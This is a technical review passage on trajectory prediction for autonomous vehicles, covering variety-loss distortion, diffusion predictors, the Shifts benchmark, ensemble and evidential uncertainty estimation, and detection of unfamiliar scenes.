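Even without collapse, a generator trained with the variety loss samples trajectories at the wrong frequencies. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved that, for large k, minimizing this loss yields a generator whose samples follow approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to one.

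The reason is easiest to see for positions along a line. If the generator draws k samples with density g, the sample nearest to a true position y is on average about 1 / (2k·g(y)) away. The expected loss is therefore

∫ p(y) / (2k · g(y)) dy

Moving a little probability from one place to another lowers this loss unless p / g² is the same everywhere, which makes g proportional to √p. Suppose 90% of cars turn left and 10% turn right, and both turns have the same spread. If the generator turns left with probability q, its loss is proportional to 0.9/q + 0.1/(1 − q):

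| Left turns among the samples | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 |

The optimum is 75% left turns and 25% right turns, because √0.9 is three times √0.1. A generator with the correct frequencies does no better than one that picks left or right with equal probability. At the optimum, the spread of trajectories within each turn also increases, by 41% if it is Gaussian. If right turns were four times as spread out as left turns, the optimum would shift to 60% left and 40% right.

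The theorem assumes many samples and a differentiable density with a limited range, and its proof covers one dimension. The theorem extends to more dimensions only if the distance to the nearest sample shrinks in proportion to 1/k. In two dimensions the samples have to fill an area, so the distance shrinks only as 1/√k. Repeating the calculation for d dimensions gives the exponent d/(d + 1) instead of ½, so 90/10 would become 81/19 in two dimensions and 88/12 in ten.

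Results on representing a distribution by a limited number of points also depend on the dimension d. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) gives the exponent d/(d + 2) for independent random points under squared distance. *Optimal random quantisers for spherically symmetric distributions* (2026) gives d/(d + s) for optimally placed points when the loss is the distance to the power s.

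With few samples, the distortion can be larger than a square root would give. If the two turns end far apart, missing the correct turn adds much more to the loss than a small error within a turn. With six samples and very little variation within each turn, the loss is proportional to 0.9(1 − q)⁶ + 0.1q⁶, where q is the share of samples that turn left, and it is lowest when q is 61%.

A good minADE does not reveal any of this, because the variety loss minimises essentially the same quantity. *Social-Implicit* (2022) shifted every sample from several predictors by 10 centimetres and found that this barely changed the best-of-many errors but did change measures of the whole distribution. In the same tests, two predictors with very similar minADE and minFDE had entirely different samples, and one predictor's samples formed a tight cluster that did not surround the true path.

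*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) reports that most current predictors output a fixed set of trajectories and train only the one nearest the truth, a practice that has continued since GANs. Many of these predictors state a separate probability for each trajectory, so the square-root result does not directly apply to those probabilities. Knoche and colleagues instead train on the negative log-likelihood, draw samples from the trained distribution, and only then choose the six trajectories that should do best on a given benchmark. This method achieved the best results on every metric of the Waymo motion prediction benchmark, so a predictor can compete without distorting its distribution.

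### Estimating a density from samples

To compute the density of one trajectory under a GAN, one would have to find every z that leads to it and measure how strongly the generator stretches the space around each. This is impractical for an ordinary network. Researchers typically use kernel density estimation instead, according to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025). The method places a small Gaussian on each of n samples and averages them:

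p̂(y) = (1/n) · [N(y; y₁, h²) + … + N(y; yₙ, h²)]

The evaluator chooses the width h, and this choice can dominate the result. Suppose all samples end at the same point on the left and the car ends up 20 metres away on the right. The negative log-likelihood is 201 if h is 1 metre and 10.5 if h is 5 metres.

The estimate also needs far more samples as the number of dimensions grows, and a path of 12 two-dimensional positions has 24 dimensions. Thiede and Brahma therefore estimate the density of the position at each time step separately. These densities are enough to map where a collision is likely, but they do not show how positions at successive time steps are related.

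They used such estimates to look for the square-root distortion in recordings from a Californian motorway. After training a generator with 100 samples per scene, they raised its estimated density to various powers and checked which power best fitted the real positions. The best single power was 2.0, which exactly undoes a square root. On held-out data, a correction fitted to each time step lowered the negative log-likelihood at 4.8 seconds from 5.50 to 5.12. The measured distortion is larger than the two-dimensional calculation predicts. Some of it may come from the density estimate, since placing a Gaussian on every sample also widens the distribution.

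Thiede and Brahma also corrected Social GAN on one pedestrian dataset. Raising its density to a power above 1, which sharpens it, helped at 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. At 1.2 seconds the best power was below 1, which flattens the density. The correction failed on harder datasets. Too many people had walked where Social GAN produced few samples. A general rule such as "square the density" can therefore make an overconfident forecast worse.

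### The discriminator as an alarm

The discriminator returns a probability that its input is real, but this probability does not reliably show whether a scene is unfamiliar. During training, the discriminator receives each scene with both the recorded future and a generated one, so the scene alone never helps it to classify. In the formula for the best discriminator, the frequency of the scene, p(x), multiplies every term and cancels out. At the junction with the tram line, the discriminator's output is an extrapolation, like the generator's.

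The discriminator's score for a trajectory is also hard to interpret. If 2% of cars make a U-turn and the generator never produces one, the best discriminator gives a U-turn a 100% chance of being real. A vehicle that treated low scores as a warning would therefore overlook the manoeuvre that its predictor had missed. Before the agent moves, the discriminator can score only the generator's samples. This may help to discard unrealistic samples, but it cannot add a future that is missing from them.

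### How repeated denoising produces a trajectory

A diffusion model needs no discriminator. In training, it takes a recorded trajectory y and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε:

y_t = √ᾱ_t · y + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The trajectory is intact at step t = 0 and almost entirely noise by the last step. A network receives the noisy trajectory y_t, the step number and information about the scene, and learns to predict the added noise ε by minimising the squared error. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the predicted noise until a clean trajectory remains.

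Squared error caused the average path at the T-junction, but a diffusion model trained with it can produce either turn, depending on the starting noise. Suppose −1 is a left turn, +1 is an equally likely right turn, and the noisy value is 0.5. Early in denoising, when √ᾱ_t is 0.1, this value could come from either turn, and the best estimate of the clean value is 0.05, close to the average. But the model takes only a small step toward that estimate. Later, when √ᾱ_t is 0.9, a value of 0.5 almost certainly comes from a right turn, and the best estimate is 0.98.

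Every recorded trajectory contributes to this loss, so a network that did not model right turns would fail to denoise them. Mode collapse is therefore less likely than in a GAN, and the method needs no variety loss. However, sampling requires repeated computation, whereas a GAN produces a sample in one run of the generator.

### cVMD and cVMDx on motorways

*Reliable Trajectory Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification with Conditioned Diffusion Models* (Neumeier, Dorn and colleagues, 2024) presents cVMD, a diffusion predictor for highD, a dataset of German motorway recordings. It generates accelerations and turning rates within physical limits, and a motion model converts them into positions. A separate encoder assigns three seconds of traffic to one of 60 scenario categories. The diffusion model receives only the category number, so it learns the range of motions that followed similar scenes.

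The encoder also supplies a measure of unfamiliarity, δ, which is the distance between the scene's encoding and the centre of its category, scaled by the spread of the training scenes there. A large δ reduces the guidance scale w in

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(with category) − w · ε(without category)

where ε̃ is the noise estimate that the model uses. A higher w makes the samples more typical of the category and less varied. This alters the frequencies, roughly as if the density were p(y | category)^(1+w) / p(y)^w. If 60% of cars in a category change lanes, against 50% overall, w = 1 raises the share to about 69% and w = 7 to about 96%. Guidance therefore exaggerates the likelier manoeuvre, whereas the variety loss exaggerates the rarer one.

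In cVMD, w falls from 7 in the most familiar scenes to 1 in unfamiliar ones. Even at 1, the model amplifies the category's influence, although an unfamiliar scene may not belong to any of the 60 categories. Adapting w reduced the average error from 1.82 metres with the best fixed value to 1.79 metres. The average entropy of the manoeuvres within a category was 0.01 bits in training but 0.39 bits on ordinary test data. The categories therefore indicated the next manoeuvre much less reliably than the training data suggested, which is a sign of overconfidence.

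cVMD was too slow for real-time use, and its published errors come from one sample per scene. As an illustration, its authors drew eight samples for one scenario and used their mean and standard deviation as a confidence band. Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, cut the denoising from 1,000 steps to 10 with a deterministic sampler, in which only the starting noise is random. In unfamiliar scenes, the new version, cVMDx, also lowers w almost to zero, which leaves the category's own distribution nearly unaltered.

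cVMDx draws nine trajectories, compresses each to two numbers and fits a mixture of up to three Gaussians. Each Gaussian is a mode, and the share of samples in it is the mode's probability. The researchers chose nine because it keeps the estimated mean within about 2.8 metres of the model's true mean with 95% confidence. That is a weak basis for probabilities. A manoeuvre with a true probability of 10% is missing from nine samples in 39% of cases, and a mixture of three Gaussians has 17 parameters to fit to 18 numbers.

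| Predictor on highD, five seconds ahead | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| cVMD, one sample | 1.79 m | 3.76 m |
| cVMDx, mean of nine samples | 1.37 m | 3.84 m |
| cVMDx, most probable mode | 1.43 m | 4.00 m |
| cVMDx, best of up to three modes | 1.33 m | 3.68 m |
| GFTNNv2, a network with a single forecast | 0.72 m | 1.80 m |

Choosing the best mode in hindsight reduced the average error by only 4 centimetres compared with the plain mean, so the modes captured little of the cars' motion that the mean missed.

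In Chugh and Dorn's comparison on highD, cVMDx had a negative log-likelihood of 11.32, against 0.51 for their deep ensemble, but the lowest calibration error, at 10 points against 12. These results are compatible because the calibration error counts how often the truth falls outside a region, while the likelihood also penalises how far outside it falls. In 31% of scenes, no cVMDx sample ended within 2 metres of the true final position, compared with 1% for the ensemble. The spread of the samples had a correlation of only 0.05 with the error, so it gave almost no indication of which forecasts to distrust.

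All of these highD results concern familiar motorways. Like a CVAE or a GAN, a diffusion model draws all its samples from one set of weights, so their spread does not include epistemic uncertainty. cVMD's δ is at least separate from this spread, and the cVMD paper suggests treating scenes with δ above a threshold as potentially unknown, but it does not test this on another dataset.

Training several diffusion models would show where their forecasts disagree, but it would take considerable computation. With guidance, each denoising step needs one forecast with the category and one without it, so nine samples of ten steps take 180 network evaluations per agent. Five such models would take 900 evaluations, while an ensemble of five networks that output their mixtures directly takes five.

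## Tests on unseen cities and weather

Corrupted scenes and held-back road layouts only imitate what a vehicle encounters in a new city. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, built a test from real changes of place and weather. Their vehicle dataset contains 600,000 ten-second scenes recorded in six places by the self-driving fleet of Yandex, a Russian technology company. Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, still described it as the only dataset available for testing both tasks.

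### Training in Moscow, testing elsewhere

The predictor receives a detailed map and five seconds of tracks for the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians, and forecasts a vehicle's next five seconds as 25 positions. It may return several weighted trajectories, and it must also return a single number, U, for its uncertainty about the whole forecast.

| Part of the data | Places | Weather | Scenes |
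|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | Dry | 388,406 |
| Development, familiar | Moscow | Dry | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | Dry, rain, snow | 9,569 |
| Final test, familiar | Moscow | Dry | 26,865 |
| Final test, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | Dry, rain, sleet, snow | 9,939 |

The standard split leaves out the wet Moscow scenes, so every test scene with rain or snow also comes from a new place, and the test cannot separate the effect of weather from the effect of location. The predictor receives no camera images, so snow can affect it only through the way agents move and through errors in their tracks. Yandex removed scenes with known system failures or physically impossible motion, which probably removed some of the worst tracking errors.

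Yandex favoured scenes in which its own predictor had made mistakes and scenes from places where its fleet seldom drove. The familiar test scenes are therefore likely to be harder to predict than ordinary Moscow traffic.

### Two measures of error

Weighted ADE averages the errors of all the returned trajectories, weighted by their stated probabilities. If a left-turn forecast with a weight of 70% is off by 1 metre and a right-turn forecast with a weight of 30% is off by 12 metres, the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3 metres. Malinin and colleagues show that this measure has a flaw similar to squared error's. Each trajectory contributes to the total separately, so the best choice for every one of them is the same central path. Suppose cars at a T-junction end up 10 metres to the left or right with equal probability, and the spread within each turn is 1 metre. The average weighted ADE is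 then 10.4 metres for forecasting both turns and 10.0 metres for forecasting the path straight off the road.

The alternative is a corrected negative log-likelihood, or cNLL. It places a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 1 metre around every forecast position, combines the trajectories by weight, and subtracts a constant so that a perfect single forecast scores zero. In the same example, the two turns score about 1 and the straight path about 51.

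For a single trajectory, cNLL is half the sum of the squared distances over the 25 positions. An error of 1 metre at every position gives 12.5 and an error of 3 metres gives 112.5, so a few bad forecasts can dominate the average. Because the spread is fixed, cNLL depends on a predictor's paths and weights but not on any ellipses it outputs.

### Retention curves

A retention curve combines the error with the uncertainty score U. Suppose a predictor makes four forecasts with errors of 8, 1, 2 and 1 metres, which average 3 metres. The evaluator replaces the forecasts by the true trajectories one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and recalculates the average over all four cases:

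| Forecast replaced | Its uncertainty | Its error | Average error afterwards | Share of forecasts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.00 m | 100% |
| First | 0.9 | 8 m | 1.00 m | 75% |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 m | 0.75 m | 50% |
| Third | 0.4 | 2 m | 0.25 m | 25% |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 1 m | 0 m | 0% |

Plotting the average error against the share retained gives the curve. With straight lines between the points, the area under it is the sum of four strips, each a quarter wide:

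0.25 × (2 + 0.875 + 0.5 + 0.125) = 0.875

A lower area is better. Replacing the forecasts with the largest errors first would give the best possible area, 0.81, and the worst order would give 2.19. A random order gives 1.5 on average, which is half the starting error.

The area depends on both the predictor's accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks its errors. A second predictor with errors half as large and completely random uncertainty would average 0.75, better than the first predictor's 0.875. Dividing the area by its value for a random order removes the effect of the errors' overall size. The first predictor then scores 0.875 / 1.5 = 0.58 and the second averages 1. This relative area is still an imperfect comparison, because the best attainable value depends on how unequal the errors are.

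Malinin and colleagues describe the curve as the performance of a system that can consult an expert in difficult cases. But no remote operator knows where another driver will be in five seconds, so the area under the curve does not measure the benefit of handing over control.

### The ensemble baselines

Malinin and colleagues adapted their baselines from the planning method Robust Imitative Planning. They used two kinds of network, both of which learn to imitate recorded driving. The behavioural-cloning network has a recurrent decoder, and the Deep Imitative Model has an invertible one. An ensemble of K networks makes its forecast in four steps:

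1. Each member draws ten trajectories.
2. Every member computes the log-likelihood of every trajectory, and the average over the members is the trajectory's score.
3. The ensemble keeps the five trajectories with the highest scores and converts these scores into weights with a softmax.
4. U is minus the average of the five scores.

U is high when even the best trajectories have a low density, either because the members' forecasts are wide or because the members disagree. The results on the final test were:

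| Measure | Behavioural cloning, one network | Behavioural cloning, five | Deep Imitative Model, one network | Deep Imitative Model, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ADE, familiar | 1.104 m | 1.028 m | 1.551 m | 1.424 m |
| Weighted ADE, shifted | 1.407 m | 1.299 m | 1.883 m | 1.754 m |
| Retention area, weighted ADE | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.458 | 0.411 |
| cNLL, all scenes | 67.9 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 56.7 |
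| Retention area, cNLL | 12.91 | 10.57 | 14.32 | 15.16 |
| AUROC for shifted scenes | 52.8% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 50.9% |

An ensemble of five behavioural-cloning networks had 8% less error than a single network in the new cities, Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, and 7% less in Moscow. The ensemble's error in the new cities was still larger than the single network's error in Moscow.

The retention area for weighted ADE fell by 12%, from 0.293 to 0.258. The average error over all scenes fell by 7%, from 1.164 to 1.082 metres, so better accuracy accounts for somewhat more than half of the improvement. The relative area fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. These figures mainly reflect performance in Moscow, since the published averages imply that only about a fifth of the forecasts in the full test were for shifted scenes.

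The Deep Imitative Model was more accurate than behavioural cloning as measured by cNLL, but it had a larger retention area. With five networks, its relative area was 0.53, compared with 0.32 for behavioural cloning. Malinin and colleagues conclude that the behavioural-cloning networks gave more informative uncertainty estimates.

The uncertainty estimate U ranked errors almost as well in the new cities as in Moscow. For five networks, the relative area for cNLL was 0.35 in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and 0.32 in Moscow. On the development data, the retention area for weighted ADE was smaller in the shifted scenes than in the familiar ones (0.205 versus 0.242), although the errors were larger. Malinin and colleagues suggest that a few very bad forecasts raised the average error in the shifted scenes, and that U correctly ranked them as the most uncertain.

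But U hardly distinguished new cities from Moscow. Across all published versions, including some that added dropout to the ensemble, its AUROC was 50.9% to 54.5% on the final test. On the development data it was 46.7% to 51.8%, so some versions were slightly more certain about the new cities than about Moscow.

### Why the new cities went undetected

Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty may be large in all the scenes. A small increase from unfamiliarity would then be hard to detect among the much larger differences between, say, busy junctions and empty roads. If U is normally distributed and averages a tenth of a standard deviation higher in the new cities, the AUROC is 52.8%, the same as for a single behavioural-cloning network. Yandex favoured difficult scenes, which probably made this problem worse.

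Many scenes in a new city are ordinary. A car that follows its lane on a dry road in Ann Arbor may look like one in Moscow. If 90% of the shifted scenes have the same distribution of uncertainty scores as the familiar ones, and the other 10% always score higher, the AUROC is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because De Vita and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts. By the same calculation, at least 42% of the shifted scenes must differ detectably from the familiar ones. But the difference may not affect the forecast. For example, a detector could recognise Ann Arbor by the width of its lanes, even if drivers there behave as predicted.

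A third explanation is that U combines the width of the forecasts with the disagreement among members, so it is not a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a single network, it includes no disagreement. Malinin and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from their mean, which penalises disagreement more heavily. For five behavioural-cloning networks, this lowered the AUROC from 52.1% to 51.4% without dropout and raised it from 53.2% to 54.5% with dropout. The published baselines do not include a score based on disagreement alone.

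The weather-forecasting part of Shifts does include one. Its ten models, built from decision trees, learned to predict air temperature from data on tropical, dry and mild climates, and half of the final test data came from snowy and polar climates. The last column below shows how well each score separates good forecasts from bad ones, measured as the area under the F1 curve as the share of accepted forecasts varies. F1 combines the share of accepted forecasts that are good with the share of good forecasts that are accepted.

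| Uncertainty score | AUROC for shifted cases | Area under the F1 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 66.0% | 52.4% |
| Variance of the ten means | 78.3% | 49.8% |
| Average KL divergence between pairs of models | 79.9% | 50.4% |

The two disagreement scores were much better at recognising new climates, and total variance was slightly better at finding errors. A single score is unlikely to be best at both, because the expected error is high at a familiar T-junction but may be low on a straight road in Ann Arbor, which is new to the model.

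Malinin and colleagues prefer to judge uncertainty estimates against the predictor's errors, since low uncertainty is justified if the predictor stays accurate in a new city. Wiederer and colleagues, who use separate modules for the two tasks, reply that a vehicle should take care in a novel scene even if the estimated uncertainty is low. Their argument is stronger for situations such as the tram junction, where no data support a low estimate. But a vehicle that slowed down everywhere in a new city would be of little use, so Malinin and colleagues have the stronger argument for routine driving.

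### Entries in the Shifts Challenge

Yandex ran a competition on the dataset in 2021, and Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* gives the retention area for cNLL as the official score. The organisers had switched to it from weighted ADE because weighted ADE handled multimodal forecasts poorly. Alexei Postnikov of SBTeam won, according to Yandex Research's *Outcomes of the Shifts Challenge*.

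*Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes the runner-up entry, which uses one network to predict trajectories and another to estimate uncertainty. The first represents lanes and tracks as a graph and returns up to five weighted trajectories. The second uses a last-layer Laplace approximation and returns its epistemic term, φᵀΣφ. Each network runs once per scene, so the method needs less computation than an ensemble.

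Their retention area was 2.62, about a quarter of the 10.57 for the baseline of five behavioural-cloning networks. Their average cNLL was also about a quarter of the baseline's, at 15.6 compared with 65.2. The relative areas were similar, at 0.34 and 0.32, so the improvement came from more accurate forecasts, with no sign of a better ranking. The forecasts also covered more of the possible futures, as the best of the five trajectories had an average error of 0.50 metres, compared with 0.82 for the baseline. However, their weighted ADE was higher, at 1.33 metres compared with 1.08.

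Pustynnikov and Eremeev found that their uncertainty estimate rose with the prediction error on the development data. They concluded that the model can detect out-of-distribution examples, but a correlation with error is not enough to establish this, and they reported no AUROC.

*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a retention area of 8.64 for a new architecture based on self-attention. This third-place score was closer to the baseline's than to the second-place entry's.

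*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) tries to improve the ranking directly by adding a second term to the training loss of both Shifts baselines. The term is intended to align the uncertainty of each forecast with its error. With the standard split, the models can learn this alignment only from errors made in dry weather in Moscow. Whether it helps in Ann Arbor depends on whether the same features of a scene indicate a difficult forecast in both cities.

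### Failure detection at unseen intersections

In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether uncertainty can identify wrong forecasts. They added a manoeuvre classifier to GRIP++, the network from the study of six intersections by Shao and colleagues. The extended network first gives probabilities for going straight, turning left, turning right and stopping, then forecasts three seconds of movement for each manoeuvre. They trained five copies on recordings from one intersection in Tianjin and tested them on that intersection, one in Bulgaria and one in the United States.

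In the table, AUROC measures how well a score detects misclassified manoeuvres, whereas in the Shifts baselines it measures how well a score detects shifted scenes.

| Measure | Tianjin | Bulgaria | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entropy, average | 0.318 | 0.299 | 0.429 |
| Entropy of single members, average | 0.250 | 0.199 | 0.280 |
| Mutual information, average | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
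| AUROC for errors, total entropy | 91.1% | 91.4% | 79.2% |
| AUROC for errors, mutual information | 86.4% | 86.3% | 75.2% |

Total entropy was lower in Bulgaria than in Tianjin, so a vehicle that monitored only this quantity would not have detected that the intersection was new. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the members, rose by about half in Bulgaria and more than doubled in the United States. As in the weather task, it was better than total entropy at detecting the shift but worse at finding errors at all three intersections.

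In Bulgaria, the ensemble members disagreed more even though each was more certain on average. This suggests that disagreement can provide information about an unfamiliar place beyond each member's own uncertainty, whereas Abe and colleagues object that members disagree more on shifted data only because each is less certain. The evidence is not conclusive, because averages over whole datasets do not compare scenes of equal uncertainty. The averages also do not show how much the scores at the three intersections overlap, so the AUROC for recognising a new intersection could still be modest.

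For trajectory errors, Shao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the members' forecast positions and used its entropy to decide which forecasts to discard. They scored the improvement on a scale from 0% for discarding in random order to 100% for discarding in perfect order. For the error of the best member, the score fell from 73% in Tianjin to 66% at new intersections in Bulgaria and 62% at new intersections in the United States.

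These figures are somewhat optimistic because the calculation uses the trajectories for the manoeuvre the agent carried out, which a vehicle would not know in advance. A score that did not use this knowledge reached 64% in Tianjin. Speed may also explain part of the result, as in the study of six intersections. Ranking by speed alone would be a useful comparison, both here and for the Shifts retention curves.

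How well such scores work depends on the predictor. On nuScenes, without a deliberate shift, the spread of trajectories from one Trajectron++ network achieved 73% of the possible improvement, and the spread from five networks achieved 78%. For PGP, a more accurate predictor, the figures were 24% and 27%. PGP samples many trajectories and clusters them into a few. Shao and colleagues suspect that these steps make the remaining spread a poor measure of uncertainty.

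### Transfer between datasets

Gilles, Sabatini and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation for Cross-dataset performance in Trajectory prediction*, widened the comparison to four datasets: Argoverse, nuScenes, INTERACTION and Shifts. They tested two predictors that were leading at the time to find which dataset transfers best to the others. They also proposed an uncertainty estimate and reported that it can improve performance across datasets.

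Wiederer and colleagues describe the estimate as the integral of a single network's heatmap, a grid of values for where an agent may go. The values in a true probability map always add up to one, so their sum would contain no information. The method can therefore work only if the heatmap's total can vary between scenes.

All these tests date from 2021 to 2023, and newer predictors have since replaced most of the networks in them. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three predictors on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo data, then did the reverse. The three performed about equally well when the training and test data came from the same dataset. After training on the smaller Argoverse 2, the smallest predictor, which had the most assumptions built into its design, generalized best. This result concerns robustness and does not show whether a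 predictor's confidence fell when its error rose.

*RetroMotion* (2025) trains on the Waymo data and forecasts vehicles in Argoverse 2 and in V2X-Seq, which has separate splits for views from vehicles, from roadside equipment and from both. One of its measures is Brier-minFDE. As with the *ControlledShifts* results, only the penalty in this score measures confidence, and it evaluates the weights of the trajectories but not the epistemic uncertainty.

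*Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification* describes SHIFT, a predictor unrelated to the Yandex dataset of the same name. SHIFT estimates epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately, and combines a Gaussian-process output with prior knowledge derived from written driving rules, such as where cars must stop. The evaluation includes training with little data and transfer between locations in nuScenes. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, so a move between them should be easier to detect than a move between two cities with the same traffic rules.

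## Detecting unfamiliar scenes without an ensemble

An ensemble of five predictors needs five runs for every forecast. Several cheaper methods try to recognise unfamiliar scenes with a single predictor. They use different information, and one of them can give a warning only after a forecast has failed:

| Method | Input | Output | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | The scene | A forecast and the amount of evidence behind it | With the forecast |
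| Density of features | The predictor's internal features | A score for how rare the features are | With the forecast |
| Gradient score | The agent's observed past and the map | The size of a gradient | With the forecast |
| Error monitoring | The errors of earlier forecasts | An alarm | After the predicted time has passed |

### Evidence as pseudo-counts

An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each manoeuvre. An evidential network outputs a distribution over these probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_k for each manoeuvre k. The forecast probability of manoeuvre k is α_k / S, where S is the sum of the parameters, and the distribution gets narrower as S increases.

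Each parameter behaves like a count that starts at 1 and rises by 1 for every recorded manoeuvre of its type. At a T-junction where 50 cars turned left and 50 turned right, the parameters are 51 and 51. At a junction without recordings, they are 1 and 1. Both pairs give a left turn a probability of 50%, but the standard deviation of that probability, √(0.25 / (S + 1)), where S is the sum of the parameters, is 5 percentage points in the first case and 29 in the second. A planner could therefore tell from a single output whether any data support the 50%.

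No two traffic scenes are identical, so a network has to estimate these counts. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, use a formula from PostNet, an earlier evidential classifier:

α_c = 1 + N_c · r(z | c)

Here z is a short encoding of the scene, N_c is the number of training scenes in class c, and r is the density of their encodings. Because a density integrates to one, the pseudo-counts for each class total N_c over all possible encodings, so a high count in one region leaves less for the others. Far from the training data, the density approaches zero and every parameter approaches 1.

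### Past behaviour, road and social context

Itkina and Kochenderfer added this formula to CoverNet, a predictor that chooses among a fixed set of trajectories, 64 in their version. They encode the agent's past behaviour, the road and the surrounding traffic separately, using four numbers for each. Each encoding produces its own 64 parameters, and the forecast uses the average of the three sets. An engineer can then see which part of the scene lacks evidence.

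They tested the method on nuScenes with two kinds of shift. In one, the training data contained only cars that had moved less than 10 metres in the past second, and the unfamiliar cars were faster. In the other, training used scenes from Singapore without roundabouts, and the unfamiliar scenes came from Boston and their descriptions mentioned roundabouts. The table shows the AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar cases.

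| Score | Faster cars | Boston roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability, one network | 24.1% | 69.0% |
| Highest class probability, ensemble of five | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Disagreement, ensemble of five | 69.3% | 55.2% |
| Disagreement, ensemble of ten | 91.3% | 55.3% |
| Pseudo-counts, one encoding | 91.9% | 75.6% |
| Pseudo-counts, three encodings | 95.5% | 83.8% |

The ordinary network was usually more confident about the fast cars it had never trained on than about the slow ones. Pseudo-counts corrected this, but the test was easy because a threshold on distance travelled would separate the two groups perfectly. The roundabouts are a better test, although some scenes labelled unfamiliar show straight roads. On the roundabouts, the ensemble's plain confidence came within about five points of the best result, so the advantage over ensembles depends a good deal on the choice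 of ensemble score.

The method made forecasts slightly worse. The average error of the most likely trajectory rose from 4.33 to 4.71 metres in the speed test and from 4.73 to 4.82 metres in the roundabout test. Itkina and Kochenderfer also report that normalizing flows, the invertible networks that estimate the densities, are slow to train and work poorly with larger encodings.

In one example with a fast car, the evidence for past behaviour fell almost to 64, the lowest possible total, while the evidence for the surrounding traffic stayed high. Averaging the three totals can make such a gap hard to detect. If the totals are 64, 6,000 and 6,000, their average is 4,021, only a third below the average for a completely familiar scene. A planner should therefore check each total separately.

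### Evidence for positions and modes

Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, extend the idea to predictors that return several paths. They start from HiVT, a transformer-based predictor, and use a Dirichlet distribution for the mode probabilities. For each coordinate of each future position, the network outputs four numbers: γ, the expected position; ν, the amount of evidence for it; and α and β, which describe the spread. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

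aleatoric = β / (α − 1)

epistemic = β / ((α − 1) · ν)

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of ν measurements is the variance of one measurement divided by ν. To get an overall score, Marvi and colleagues add the two parts and average the sum over the path. They then multiply by K / S, where K is the number of modes and S is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, and average over the modes.

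On Argoverse 2, one run took 5.6 milliseconds, while dropout and an ensemble each took almost nine times as long. The version with evidential positions had a minADE of 0.83 metres, compared with 0.91 for the ensemble and 1.06 for the original HiVT. Its retention area was also the lowest, at 0.32 compared with 0.34 and 0.37. Dividing each method's area by its minADE gives 0.39, 0.37 and 0.35, so the evidential version's lower area came from more accurate forecasts, not from better ranking of errors.

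The scores were useful for choosing training data. Marvi and colleagues trained on half of the dataset and then added another quarter. Adding the scenes with the highest uncertainty gave a minADE of 0.81 metres, compared with 0.85 for a random quarter and 0.83 for training on the whole dataset. They tested the uncertainty only on data similar to the training data, so it is unclear whether it rises in a new city. PostNet uses a density to make the evidence decrease for scenes far from the training data, but their network outputs the evidence directly, without this constraint.

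### Whether the evidence tracks a lack of data

Recordings show what each car did, but they contain no correct value for the amount of evidence. For the position forecasts above, the likelihood of an outcome depends on ν and β only through the combination β(1 + ν) / ν. With α = 3, the following two settings therefore give exactly the same density to every possible position:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
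|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 m² | 1.00 m² |
| 100 | 3.96 | 1.98 m² | 0.02 m² |

No amount of recorded traffic could show which setting is right. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proved that both this family and the Dirichlet family have this problem when the loss scores the averaged forecast. Other evidential losses score each possible forecast and average the scores. Putting all the probability on a single forecast minimises these losses, so the epistemic uncertainty disappears.

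Evidential methods avoid both outcomes by adding a regulariser, a loss term that favours low evidence. Jürgens and colleagues show that the regulariser's strength sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. In a simulation, they compared the uncertainty ranges of evidential networks with the real variation among 100 ordinary networks trained on fresh samples. The two differed substantially, especially where there were no data. Marvi and colleagues use a loss in which one penalty grows with the forecast error multiplied by the evidence. This penalty can lower ν at a junction with thousands of recordings just because drivers there behave in varied ways.

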